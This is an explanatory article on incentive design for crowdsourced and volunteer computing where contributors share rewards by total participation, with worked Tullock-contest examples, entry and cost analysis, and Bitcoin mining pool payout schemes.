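# Incentive design for crowdsourced and volunteer computing when each contributor's payoff depends on total participation

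## What does it mean for a contributor's payoff to depend on total participation?

Crowdsourced and volunteer computing projects rely on many independent people to complete a large job by contributing their computers, data or judgement, sometimes for pay. In many of these projects, what each person gains depends on how much everyone else contributes. This affects how hard people work and whether they take part at all.

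Suppose a project pays a total of 100 a day for computing work and splits the money in proportion to the work each person does. Half an hour of running a home machine counts as one unit of work and costs its owner 1 in electricity and wear. Each owner has to choose how long to run the machine without knowing how many others will do the same. If everyone who takes part does 9 units, each person's payoff still depends on how many people take part. With ten people, each collects 10 and keeps 1 after costs. With five, each collects 20 and keeps 11. With twenty, each collects 5 and loses 4.

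The owner of the machine is a contributor, meaning a person or firm that supplies computing power, data or labour. The requester runs the project, sets the reward rule and uses the work. A contributor's cost includes electricity, time and opportunity cost, which is what the machine or the hours could have earned elsewhere. The reward-cost ratio, R/c, is the reward divided by the cost of one unit of work, and is 100 here. The ratio matters more than either number alone, since doubling both the reward and the cost does not change the best choice. In *A Stochastic Game Framework for Analyzing Computational Investment Strategies in Distributed Computing*, Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues (2018) analyse a project that shares its reward by computing power and find that identical contributors invest in proportion to this ratio.

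Write x for one contributor's work and X for total participation, the sum of everyone's work. The contributor's payoff is then 100·x/X − x. Game theorists call this an aggregative game, which *The Use of Symmetry for Models with Variable-size Variables* (2023) defines as one where each player's payoff depends on the player's own choice and on some aggregate of all the choices. So the contributor only has to guess the total work of everyone else. Eighty-one units reduce the contributor's reward by the same amount whether they come from nine neighbours or a single warehouse.

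### Finding an equilibrium

At an equilibrium, no contributor gains by changing only their own contribution. Suppose just two people, Ana and Ben, share the 100, and each begins at 10 units. Each collects 50 and keeps 40 after costs. If Ana doubles her work to 20 units, she collects two thirds of the money and keeps about 47, while Ben keeps only about 23. Ben's best reply is about 25 units, and Ana's best reply to that is also 25. Neither then has a reason to change, because each keeps 25 and would keep only 24.98 by doing one unit more or less. Both were better off at 10 units each, but without an agreement each would gain by doing more.

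The same check shows why each contributor does 9 units in the opening case. If nine others do 9 units each, a tenth contributor keeps 1.00 by doing 9 and 0.99 by doing either 8 or 10, so nobody has a reason to change how much they do.

Unlike Ana and Ben, contributors may have to choose how much work to do before they know the size of the group. *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019) gives the equilibrium amount of work in this case as the average of the amounts that suit each possible group size, weighted by how likely each size is. If everyone who takes part thinks it equally likely that there is one other contributor or nine, each does 17 units, halfway between 25 and 9. That is too little for a group of two and far too much for a group of ten. Dhamal and colleagues argue that contributors who repeat the game and watch each other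 can correct such errors, and so would probably settle into the equilibrium.

An equilibrium may not be the outcome the requester wants. A rule is incentive compatible when the behaviour the requester wants is also each contributor's best choice. If the project split the 100 according to reported hours without checking them, every contributor would do best to exaggerate, so the rule would not be incentive compatible for honest reporting.

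### The projects in question

In volunteer computing, people donate their computers' spare capacity to research. A program on the volunteer's computer requests a job from the project's server, works on it in the background, sends back the result and requests another. SETI@home, which looked for signs of extraterrestrial life in radio signals, started in 1999, and Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, followed in 2000. Each drew several hundred thousand volunteers. Many such projects keep a score of each volunteer's work but pay no money.

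Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies use proof-of-work mining to decide who adds the next batch of transactions to the shared ledger. Computers race to find a rare input for which a mathematical function gives an acceptable output. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a miner's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing power in the race. The winner receives a reward in coin. Mining is permissionless, meaning anyone can join without being vetted.

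In a crowdsourcing contest, a requester posts a problem and a prize. Many people may work on the problem, each bearing their own costs, but the requester pays only for the best entry or the best few. Boosey and colleagues note that TopCoder, which runs programming contests, and XPRIZE, which runs large innovation prizes, both accept a solution even when there is only one entrant. A lone entrant can therefore win with very little effort.

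Several parties can also train one AI model together. In federated learning, they train on their combined data, often without sharing the data directly, and all get a better model than they could have made alone. Other projects pool hardware. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training a language model over the internet on individuals' graphics cards. Contributors may come and go without warning, and the value of the finished model stays among them. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports a live run that produced a model with 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Anyone could submit updates without registering, and a scoring mechanism called Gauntlet rewarded the useful ones.

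Finally, people sell judgement by marking objects in photographs, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, or writing questions that test AI systems. The requester often offers a set price per item. Other workers still affect each person's earnings when the budget or the stock of items is limited, because each extra worker leaves less for the rest. Quality is also harder to measure than computing work. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats measuring the usefulness of each contribution as the first step in any fair scheme for paying people for data.

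### Dilution, competition and shared benefit

Other people's participation can dilute a shared reward, compete for a prize, or help to produce something that everyone enjoys.

Dilution always lowers what a given amount of work earns, as it did for the machine owner when twenty people turned up instead of ten. It can either raise or lower the amount of work a contributor has reason to do. Ben had reason to work *more* once Ana did, because 10 units were no longer enough to hold a good share. In a crowd, a contributor has reason to work less as the others do more. When the others' total is 81 units, the best reply is 9, and when it reaches 100, the best reply is to switch the machine off. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) explains why in the case of mining, where each further unit of power adds less to a miner's chance of the reward than the unit before it. With ten contributors at 9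 units each, the average unit earns 1.11, but a tenth unit from any one of them would bring that person only 0.99, which is less than it costs.

Dilution occurs only when the total reward stays fixed as the crowd grows. Dhamal and colleagues also model a race in which more total power means that somebody solves the puzzle sooner, so rewards arrive faster. Extra participants then don't reduce the rate at which each unit of power earns. In equilibrium, contributors with costs below a certain threshold run at full power and those above it stay out, and neither group needs to know how many others are present.

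Competition for a prize can create the same dependence on total participation. If each contributor's chance of winning equals their share of the work, as in mining, the *expected* payoff is the same as the machine owner's, but the actual payoff depends more on luck. When the best entry wins the whole prize, the total matters less than the strongest rival. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports this pattern in a laboratory experiment. Students were told how well three possible opponents had done at adding up numbers, then chose whether to compete. The best opponent's score kept people out when one winner took the whole prize, while the opponents' average score did so when contestants shared the prize in proportion to their results.

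Most contestants, though not all, try less hard when they face more rivals. Terwiesch and Xu argued in 2008 that every solver cuts back as more enter, since each has a smaller chance of winning. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects this claim by showing that a larger contest raises the standard the best solvers have to beat, and some of them respond by working harder. *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues, 2013) supports this with data from 774 software contests with 2,796 contestants, where most people did worse as the number of rivals grew, while the most skilled did better. Contestants were randomly assigned to contests, so the pattern is unlikely to come from strong contestants seeking out crowded ones.

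A requester may still want many contestants. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 software contests and found that additional rivals weaken everyone's incentive to put in effort but raise the chance that someone finds an exceptional answer. The second effect outweighed the first for uncertain problems but not for well-understood ones.

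A project can also move from competition to dilution by changing its payment rule. A training network on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for AI work, used to have winner-takes-all rewards. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes its successor, in which the former competitors train one model together and payment is proportional to the work each machine does.

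When contributors share a benefit, each gains from the others' work even without doing any. Suppose the project pays nothing, but each unit of work improves a common result by an amount worth 0.3 to each of ten contributors. A unit costs its contributor 1 and returns 0.3 to that person, so a contributor who counts only money does nothing, even though the unit is worth 3 to the group. If all ten do 9 units, each comes out 18 ahead; one who does nothing while the others carry on comes out 24.3 ahead. Enjoying a shared result while leaving the cost to others is called free riding. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) describes data for a common model in these terms, as a good that any number of people can use repeatedly once someone has produced it.

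In a worked case with twenty participants, *Collaboration in Participant-Centric Federated Learning* (2022) finds that sixteen contribute nothing in equilibrium and still receive the model. *Paid with Models* (2024) proves that, without an incentive scheme, nobody contributes if each participant's costs are private and nobody has a valuable alternative to fall back on. Both results assume that participants care only about the model and what it costs them. Several hundred thousand people ran SETI@home, so volunteers must have other motives too.

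Shared benefit can also increase effort. If ten teams each build one stretch of a flood wall around an island, whether the island stays dry depends on the lowest stretch, so a team has good reason to build high only if it expects the others to. Expectations of high or low participation can therefore be self-fulfilling. The flood wall example has many equilibria, one for each height the teams might settle on, whereas the 0.3 example has only one.

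### How much each person does and how many take part

Total participation can grow because each person does more or because more people join. Work on incentives often doesn't distinguish between the two, although a rule can change one without changing the other.

With free entry, people join until one more entrant would no longer cover the costs of taking part. When ten people share a daily reward of 100 in equilibrium, each keeps 1 after running costs. An eleventh would reduce that to 0.83. If everyone could earn 0.90 a day with the same machine elsewhere, ten would join and the eleventh would stay away. The ten would spend 90 on running costs and give up 9 of other income, which together use up almost all of the reward. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* states the limiting case for mining, in which free entry would drive each miner's profit to zero if all miners had equal costs. Miners with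 cheaper power or better machines can still earn a profit.

Entry stops only if participating has some cost, which can include giving up what a contributor could earn elsewhere. In the shared-reward example, the payoff shrinks as people join but never reaches zero, so if contributors couldn't earn 0.90 elsewhere, another person would always gain by joining. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) reaches a similar result for mining, where the cost is the price of hardware. If hardware were free, expected profit in its model would stay positive however much computing power had joined, so entry would never stop.

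*Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2010) reports an experiment that separates the decision to enter from the decision about how much to spend. Groups of six students chose between a sure 10 points and a contest in which each entrant's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. With a prize of 50, the theory predicts two entrants who spend 12.5 each. With a prize of 200, it predicts four who spend 37.5 each, or 150 in total. If only two had entered for the larger prize, they would have spent 50 each, or 100 in total, so the extra entrants raise total spending but lower spending per person. Individual spending alone therefore understates the effect of the larger prize, while the total alone doesn't show that each contestant spends less because more people entered.

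Theorists sometimes study participation alone, leaving out how much effort people choose to make. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) assumes that people decide only whether to enter, so the outcome depends on the ratio of the prize to the cost of entry. In that model, a single winner-take-all prize is never the best design once the prize exceeds about 2.7 times that cost. Leaving out effort may not change predictions about participation much. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) lets contestants choose both their contest and their effort, and finds that they spread themselves across contests just as they would in a model without effort.

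In an adding-up experiment by Cason and colleagues, the difference in output between two prize rules depended on whether the work of people outside the contest was counted. Students entered 62 percent of the contests that shared a prize of 100 experimental francs according to results, and 41 percent of those that gave the same prize to one winner. Individual performance did not differ significantly between the two rules. The shared prize produced 40 percent more correct sums inside the contest, 1,509 against 1,077, because more people entered. Those who stayed out were also adding up numbers and were paid a fixed amount per answer. Including their work, the totals were nearly equal, at 2,580 with the shared prize and 2,517 with the single winner.

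## How much does each person contribute when a fixed reward is shared in proportion to work?

If ten machine owners share a reward of 100 a day in proportion to their work, and each unit of work costs 1, each owner does 9 units a day in equilibrium. The same calculation works for any reward R, cost c and number of contributors n. It comes from a model that the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win a favour such as a monopoly. In a Tullock contest, each person's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's spending. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests*, a survey of this research, that the same expression can stand for the fraction of the prize a person receives, which makes the contest a model of proportional sharing.

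### From one person's choice to the equilibrium

A contributor who does x units out of a total of X earns R·x/X − c·x. An extra unit of work earns the going rate, R/X, but it also enlarges the total and so lowers the rate on every unit the contributor was already doing. Allowing for both, a small amount of extra work raises the reward, per unit, by

(R/X) · (1 − x/X).

The contributor gains by working more while the reward from an extra unit of work exceeds its cost c, and by working less once it falls below c. The best choice is therefore where the two are equal. With X = 90 and x = 9, the reward from an extra unit is 1.11 × 0.9 = 1, which equals the cost of a unit.

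Setting the expression equal to c and rearranging gives the contributor's share of the work:

x/X = 1 − c·X/R.

Everyone's shares must add up to 1. If all n contributors have the same cost, then n(1 − c·X/R) = 1, which gives the total:

X = (R/c) · (n − 1)/n.

Dividing the total work by n gives each person's work, (R/c)(n − 1)/n². Each person collects R/n and spends R(n − 1)/n² on the work, which leaves a profit of R/n².

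There is no other equilibrium. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) shows why with a version of the share equation. Each contributor's best share falls as the total work rises, so the shares can add up to 1 at only one total.

Ana and Ben, who each do 25 units when they share a reward of 100, would both prefer that each do 10. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) shows that a go-between who chooses a plan for both of them, perhaps at random, can't bring this about if the contest's equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player loses by departing from it alone. Any other plan leaves at least one player better off ignoring it. The proof covers a single round, so it doesn't exclude deals that rest on a binding contract or the threat of later retaliation.

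### Why recruiting more people soon stops adding work

With a reward of 100 and a cost of 1, the formulas give these results:

| Contributors | Work each | Total work | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 95 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Going from two contributors to five adds 30 units of work, while going from twenty to a hundred adds only 4. An eleventh contributor would do 8.26 units, but the other ten would each cut back from 9 to 8.26, so the total would rise by less than 1. Total work cannot exceed R/c, which is 100 here. Cornes and Hartley explain this limit by noting that anyone can do nothing and lose nothing, so nobody accepts a loss in equilibrium and the contributors' combined costs cannot exceed the reward.

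Total work has no such ceiling as the reward rises. If the requester doubles the reward to 200, each of the ten people does 18 units, total work doubles to 180 and each person's profit doubles to 2. Halving everyone's unit cost to 0.5, for example through cheaper electricity, also doubles the work, but each person's profit stays at 1 because R/n² does not depend on c. The requester gets twice the work for the same 100.

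### When people can choose whether to join

Joining often has a fixed cost, F, however much a person works. It might be the value of the time needed to install the software, or the income the machine could have earned elsewhere. People keep joining as long as the profit R/n² covers F, so the number of contributors is about √(R/F), rounded down. Cornes and Hartley derive the exact condition for people who decide one after another: n people enter if the profit with n contributors covers F and the profit with n + 1 does not.

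Suppose again that each machine could earn 0.90 a day elsewhere. With a reward of 100, √(100/0.90) is 10.5, so ten people join. With a reward of 200, it is 14.9, so fourteen join and each does about 13.3 units, for a total of 186. Doubling the reward raises the number of contributors by 40 percent and each person's work by 47 percent. In general, both grow roughly with the square root of the reward, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the reward.

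If the project had been closed to newcomers, the original ten would have done 180 units in total, almost as much as the fourteen do in the open project. Opening it mainly changes who gains. Each of the ten would keep 2 in the closed project, while each of the fourteen keeps 1.02 in the open one, slightly more than the 0.90 they could earn elsewhere.

Fixed costs also use up part of the reward. Putting n = √(R/F) into the formula for the total gives

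X = (R − √(R·F))/c.

If joining costs 1, the requester gets 90 units of work. If joining costs 25, only two people enter, and the requester gets 50 units for the same reward of 100. Each of the two spends 25 on joining and 25 on work, and keeps nothing. Cornes and Hartley likewise point out that, in contests generally, a small number of entrants need not mean that those entrants are doing well. A requester can therefore get more work for the same reward by making joining easier, although most of the gain comes from the first reductions. Cutting the joining cost from 25 to 1 adds 40 units, and cutting it from 1 to 0.01 adds only 9.

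### When contributors have different costs

The share equation still holds if c is replaced by each person's own cost. A person's share is above zero only if their cost is below R/X, the going rate per unit. When k people take part, their shares add up to 1, so the going rate equals the sum of their costs divided by k − 1.

In *Strategic Investments in Distributed Computing*, a later version of their 2018 paper, Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues use this rule to work out who contributes to a volunteer-computing project that shares a reward in proportion to computing power. They add people in ascending order of cost and stop when the next person's cost would not be below the going rate with that person included.

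Suppose Ana and Ben each have a cost of 1 per unit of work, and Cara, who pays more for electricity, has a cost of 3. With only Ana and Ben, the going rate is (1 + 1)/1 = 2, which covers both their costs. Adding Cara would raise it to (1 + 1 + 3)/2 = 2.5, which is still below her cost, so she stays out. Ana and Ben do 25 units each, the same as they would without her.

The order matters because other groups can pass the same test. If only Ana and Cara were working, the rate would be 4, which covers both their costs. But Ben, whose cost is 1, would then start up his machine. His work would push the rate below 3, and Cara would leave. Only the group built up from the cheapest contributors leaves nobody outside it with a reason to join.

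Raising the reward does not get Cara to take part. The going rate depends only on the participants' costs, so if the requester doubles the reward, Ana and Ben double their work and the rate stays at 2. Cara would join if her cost fell below 2. At a cost of 1.5, which is 50% higher than Ana's and Ben's, she would do about 8 units of work, a third of the 24.5 that each of them would do.

The requester gets less work for the same reward when contributors' costs differ widely. Ana and Cara on their own would do 25 units between them for the whole reward of 100, and Ana would keep 56 of it as profit. A low-cost contributor can keep an advantage even in a large crowd. Cornes and Hartley give an example in which a single efficient contestant faces more and more ordinary ones. If the ordinary contributors have a cost of 1 per unit and one firm has a cost of 0.5, the total approaches 100 units as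 the crowd grows, but the firm does half of the work and makes a profit of 25. If there are many such firms, the reward per unit falls below 1 and the ordinary contributors drop out.

### Power that is always on, and people who come and go

In their volunteer-computing model, Dhamal and colleagues include a fixed block of computing power, which represents large operators who run constantly at the same level regardless of who else takes part. The block collects its share of the reward. Suppose an operator runs 47.5 units a day alongside the ten contributors with a cost of 1. Each of the ten then does 4.75 units instead of 9, so most of the operator's power replaces theirs and the total rises only from 90 to 95. A block of 100 units would drive out all ten, because the reward per unit would be no higher than their cost even before any of them started.

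With a fixed block, the size of the reward does affect who takes part. Suppose Cara's cost is 1.5 and a block of 25 units runs beside her, Ana and Ben. At a reward of 100, the going rate is about 1.46 and Cara stays out. She joins once the reward passes 112.5, while Ana and Ben join once it passes 25. Dhamal and colleagues prove that the total keeps rising as the reward brings in contributors with higher costs, even though each newcomer makes the others cut back. In their plots, the total stays equal to the block until the reward is large enough to attract someone, then climbs in nearly straight segments.

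In the model, people also arrive and leave at random, each with their own average rates. Software on each machine adjusts its power according to who is present, so a contributor's strategy is a list of power levels, one for each group that might be there. The best list does not depend on how often people arrive or leave. Ana's work now does not affect the reward per hour, how long the project runs or who turns up next, so she does best by treating each moment as a separate game. While she is alone with Ben, she works at a rate of 25 units a day, and when eight more people with the same cost arrive, she drops to 9.

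A contributor's earnings do depend on the arrival and departure rates, because these determine how often she shares the reward with two people and how often with ten. In simulations with 10,000 potential contributors of equal cost, Dhamal and colleagues found that faster arrivals reduced expected earnings. Faster departures reduced competition but also made a contributor more likely to be absent and earning nothing, and the second effect was generally larger. The average amount of work also changes with the rates, since the same list of power levels produces a different average when the crowd is usually larger.

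This argument assumes that the requester fixes the project's length in advance, so it does not apply to the same paper's model of a race to solve a problem.

### Rewarding work more or less steeply

A requester can change how strongly the reward depends on work by raising each contribution to a power r before calculating the shares. Contributor i then receives the fraction

xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ).

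A more general rule pays each person in proportion to their work raised to the power r. With r = 1, this is proportional sharing. With r = 0, everyone gets the same amount regardless of how much they work. With r = 2, someone who does twice as much work as a rival receives four times as much money. As r grows without limit, the biggest contributor's share approaches the whole reward.

He, Yao and colleagues explain why economists use this formula so widely in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024). Earlier proofs showed that no other rule meets three conditions: working more raises your own chance of winning and lowers everyone else's, the odds between two contestants don't depend on whether a third takes part, and multiplying everyone's effort by the same number doesn't change anyone's chance. Corchón doubts the second condition. In his example, two teams in a three-team league each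 win the title half the time, but one of them would always win if the third team withdrew. His objection matters when the formula only approximates how a judge or a market picks winners, but not when a requester writes the formula into the payment rule, because the condition then holds automatically.

With n identical contributors, the same steps as before give r(n − 1)R/(n²c) units of work each, which is r times the earlier amount. Each person's profit is

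R · (n − r(n − 1))/n².

This is negative when r is greater than n/(n − 1), and nobody would take part at a loss. A symmetric equilibrium without randomising therefore exists only if r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contributors and about 1.11 for ten.

In the running example with ten people, r = 1.1 gives 9.9 units each and a profit of 0.10. With r = 1.2, the formula gives 10.8 units each, which costs more than the reward of 10, so each person would do better to quit. But everyone quitting is not an equilibrium either, because any one person could then collect the whole 100 for almost no work. In one possible outcome, six people do 16.7 units each and break even while the other four do nothing. In another, all ten choose their effort at random. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) finds that the expected profit in this symmetric case is zero.

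Up to that limit, a steeper rule can raise total work as a larger crowd would. Two contributors do 50 units in total when r = 1 and 100 units when r = 2, as much as an unlimited crowd would do under proportional sharing. A steep rule can also be a requester's best choice when contributors can leave for other projects. Deng and colleagues studied requesters who compete for the same contestants, each wanting as much total effort as possible, and found that it is an equilibrium for every requester to choose an r of 2 or more. A less steep rule attracts more people, but not enough to make up for the lower effort from each.

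Steepness also affects how people register. When r = 0.5, 9 units from one account count as 3, but 9 units split evenly between two accounts count as 4.2, so contributors gain from identity splitting, in which one person registers as several. When r is above 1, they gain by combining their work under one name. Only when r = 1 is there no reason to do either.

The outcome is also harder to predict when r is above 1. A study by He and colleagues lets every contestant have a different skill and a different r. If nearly everyone has an r of at most 1 or above 2, a computer can quickly find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, or show that none exists. If many contestants have an r between 1 and 2, even deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of contestants grows. Approximate answers are still feasible. A requester who wants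 to predict how much work a reward will buy therefore has a good reason to keep r at 1 or below.

### Holding back part of the reward

Proportional sharing is poor value for the requester when few people take part, because the requester pays the whole reward regardless. With a reward of 100, two contributors provide 50 units of work, and a lone contributor can collect the full 100 for a token amount. *Can Early Joining Participants Contribute More?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) considers projects that pay phone users for sensor readings, and addresses this problem by adding a fictitious contributor who is credited with e₀ units of work. A real contributor who does x of the X units of real work then receives R·x/(e₀ + X), where R is the reward, and the requester keeps the fictitious contributor's share.

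Suppose the requester advertises a reward of 200 and sets e₀ at 75. Ana and Ben then do 37.5 units each. Their 75 units are half of the 150 total, which includes the invented work, so the requester pays out 100. Plain sharing of a 100 reward would have produced 50 units. Ana and Ben each keep 12.5 after the cost of their work, instead of 25. If Ana were alone, she would do about 47 units and collect about 78, because the invented 75 would still count toward the total.

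Adding a fictitious contributor helps less as the crowd grows. In the calculations by Xu and colleagues, it can at most raise the work bought per unit of money from 0.5 to nearly 1 with two contributors, and from 0.99 to nearly 1 with a hundred. The requester also gives up a predictable bill. In the example above, ten contributors would do 113 units of work and collect 120.

A larger e₀ gives better value, but anyone whose cost is above R/e₀ will not start. That is risky when people arrive at random and a project may depend on whoever is there. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend setting e₀ at a fixed fraction of the reward, mainly to protect against days when only one or two people take part.

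### Relaxing the assumptions

The equations assume that contributors know one another's costs, and someone who is wrong about them can lose by taking part. If Cara, whose cost is 3, wrongly believed that Ana's and Ben's costs were also 3, she would do 7.4 units and lose about 9. Dhamal and colleagues suggest that contributors could declare their costs through the project's software, but accept that they might not do so truthfully.

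Publishing the total amount of work may be a better solution, because contributors need to know only the total about the others. He and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Elkind and co-authors that, when r is at most 1, people who keep adjusting towards their best reply reach the equilibrium from any starting point. Cara, for example, would notice she was losing money and stop.

The simple formulas no longer apply when people must choose once, without seeing the total. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) considers contestants who each know only how much the prize is worth to them, which is equivalent to knowing only their own cost. No formula for the equilibrium is known, even when r is at most 1 and the contestants are alike in every other respect. A computer can approximate it, and the calculation took less than two seconds for two contestants.

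The assumption of a constant cost per unit matters more, because the ceiling on total work depends on it. Many people can lend an idle machine for an hour at almost no cost, but a tenth hour would cost them much more because they need the computer themselves. Suppose the cost of each extra unit rises steadily from near zero to 1 at the ninth. Ten contributors would still do 9 units each, but twenty would do about 6.5 each, or 131 in total, and a hundred would do almost 300 in total. Recruiting keeps adding work because each newcomer can contribute some hours at very low cost. Cornes and Hartley's results imply that the ceiling is the reward divided by the cost of a person's first unit, so there is no ceiling if that unit is free.

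Rising costs also weaken the effect of the reward. Corchón proves that, when everyone has the same rising costs, each person's work still increases with the reward and decreases with the number of contributors. But doubling the reward no longer doubles the work. In the example just given, it would raise each of the ten contributors' work from 9 units to 12.7. Running time also limits work. If a unit is half an hour of running time, one computer can do at most 48 units a day. Ana and Ben would reach that limit if the reward rose to 200, because the formula gives 50 units each.

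The equations assume that contributors are risk neutral, caring only about their average earnings. This is reasonable when the project divides the reward, since each of ten contributors receives 10 every day. If the project instead gives the whole 100 to one person, with chances proportional to work, each contributor loses 9 on about nine days in ten and gains 91 on the other. The average profit is still 1 a day, but people who dislike risk will tend to do less than 9 units of work. Cornes and Hartley note that risk aversion can lower spending when contestants cannot divide the prize. Miners who form pools and split their winnings largely avoid this problem, because each receives small, regular payments in proportion to their work.

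## What changes when the same work is paid for in other ways?

When ten contributors share a reward of 100 a day, they do 90 units of work in total and earn 1.11 per unit. If the requester instead pays a set price of 1.11 per unit, doing an extra unit no longer lowers a contributor's pay for the units already done. Each unit costs a contributor 1 to do, so every further unit earns a profit of 0.11, and each contributor leaves the machine running all day. A machine can do at most 48 units a day, so the ten contributors do 480 and the requester owes 533 instead of 100.

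At a price of 0.99, the same ten people would do nothing. Under pay per unit, contributors do no work when the price is below their cost and as much as they can when it is above, whereas under proportional sharing, work rises smoothly with the reward. A set price can also attract people whom a shared reward cannot. Cara, whose cost is 3, would not join Ana and Ben's project for a share of the reward, however large, but at a price of 3.10 she would run her machine all day. The requester would then pay 446 for 144 units, and about 202 of that would be profit for Ana and Ben, whose costs are 1.

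In a real crowd, costs vary between people and from hour to hour, which spreads the jump out. In the earlier example of rising costs, the ninth unit costs 1, so a price of 1 per unit buys nine units from each contributor. Ten people then do 90 units for a total payment of 90, and a hundred people do 900 units for 900. A shared reward of 100 would draw almost 300 units from the same hundred people.

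A requester can cap its spending by limiting how much work it will pay for. *Opportunity-Cost-Driven Reward Mechanisms for Crowd-Sourced Computing Platforms* (Zheng, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that pays a set price per unit up to a fixed number of units. If contributors do more, the platform splits the maximum payment in proportion to the work each person did. With a limit of 90 units at 1.11 each, the ten contributors again do 9 units each. With a limit of 50 units at 2 each, they still do 90 units, because they are again competing for shares of 100, and they earn 1.11 per unit rather than the advertised 2.

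### Paying when a problem is solved

Some projects pay for a solution instead of for work. In the race that Dhamal and colleagues model, whoever solves a problem first gets a reward r, and each unit of work has the same small chance, γ, of producing the solution.

Take r = 100 and γ = 0.02. If all contributors together do X units a day, they solve 0.02·X problems a day. A contributor who does x of those units wins a fraction x/X of the rewards, so their average daily income is

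γX · (x/X) · r = γ·r·x = 2x.

The total X cancels out because other people's work reduces a contributor's chance of winning each reward but makes the rewards come sooner by the same factor. Each unit of work earns 2 on average, as it would at a set price of 2. Ana and Ben, with costs of 1, gain 1 per unit and run their machines all day. Cara, with a cost of 3, would lose 1 per unit and does nothing. The result is the same if the project splits the 100 according to each person's computing power when the solution is found.

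Ana gains nothing by working slowly to make a profitable problem last longer. If she were alone, at half speed she would take twice as long, spend the same 50 on average and collect the same 100. If others are also searching, slowing down gives them a better chance of winning. Dhamal and colleagues prove that full power remains the best choice when people arrive and leave at random. They expect this could fail if the solving rate did not rise in proportion to total power.

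Adding contributors produces a solution faster, but the requester still pays 100 for it. A solution takes 50 units of work on average, which Ana and Ben finish in about twelve and a half hours and ten such contributors finish in two and a half. If the requester posts a new problem as soon as someone solves the last one, however, its daily cost rises without limit as more people contribute, averaging 192 with two contributors and 960 with ten.

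Dhamal and colleagues present Bitcoin mining as their main example, but the model fits mining only in the short run. Doger and Ulukus (2026) explain in *Power Adjusting Games Under Block-Dependent Pool Payout Schemes* that the network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle to keep solutions arriving at a constant rate in the long run. In effect, γ falls when computing power joins. If the network allowed one solution a day in the example, ten machines running all day would push γ down to 1/480, and a unit of work would earn only 0.21. Contributors would then switch machines off until total work fell to around 100 units, the ceiling R/c from proportional sharing, where a unit earns roughly what it costs. Mining therefore works like pay per unit between adjustments and like a shared reward over the long run.

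### How pools divide irregular income

A contributor with an average income of 2 per unit can go for long periods without earning anything. *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (Rosenfeld, 2011) gives the example of a miner whose machine earned about 0.6 bitcoin a day on average but had only a 1.2 percent chance of earning anything on a given day. He could expect to wait about three months for a reward, and after three months without one, he could still expect to wait three more.

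Miners therefore join pools. To measure each member's work, a pool's operator asks for *shares*, which are results that meet a looser standard than full solutions and so turn up far more often. Miners can find shares only by doing the search. If each unit of work yields one share, and one share in 50 is also a full solution worth 100, a share is worth 2 on average.

Under pay-per-share, the operator pays 2, less a fee, for each share as soon as it arrives, and keeps the reward for every solution. Members get pay per unit and the operator takes on all the luck. Ignoring the fee, the operator gains 60 if a solution comes after 20 shares and loses 140 if it comes after 120. Rosenfeld calculates that an operator who charges a fee f and wants the chance of bankruptcy to stay below δ needs a reserve of at least

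B · ln(1/δ) / (2f),

where B is the reward for a solution. With a fee of 2 percent and a bankruptcy risk of one in a thousand, the reserve is about 173 rewards. That is why pay-per-share pools usually charge more.

The operator can avoid this risk by waiting for a solution and splitting the reward among all the shares submitted since the last one, a period called a round. Unlike in ordinary proportional sharing, nobody knows how long a round will last. Once members have submitted 100 shares without success, a new share will earn less than half its fair value of 2, while shares early in a round earn more than 2 on average. A member can therefore profit by working for the pool only at the start of each round and then moving elsewhere, which is called pool hopping. Rosenfeld puts the best moment to leave at 43.5 percent of the expected length of a round, or about 22 shares here. In the worst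 case, loyal members lose 43 percent of what they are due. A reward for a fixed day's work avoids this problem because the day cannot end early and make the first shares more valuable.

Pay-per-last-N-shares removes the advantage by dividing each reward among the most recent N shares, regardless of the round in which members submitted them. If N is 100, each of those shares receives 1. A share stays in the window until members submit 100 more. They find an average of two solutions in that time, so the share earns 2 on average, no matter when its owner submits it. Rosenfeld's proof that hopping doesn't pay assumes that the difficulty and the reward stay constant. The operator pays out only what the pool has won, so the members share the effects of good and bad luck. They also wait longer for their money, and newcomers earn less than their due until their shares fill the window.

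Members can exploit a pool by delaying their reports as well as by hopping. *Incentive Compatibility of Bitcoin Mining Pool Reward Functions*, by Schrijvers, Bonneau and colleagues, defines a reward scheme as incentive compatible if a member who finds a full solution will report it immediately. Splitting each round's reward fails this test even when there is only one pool.

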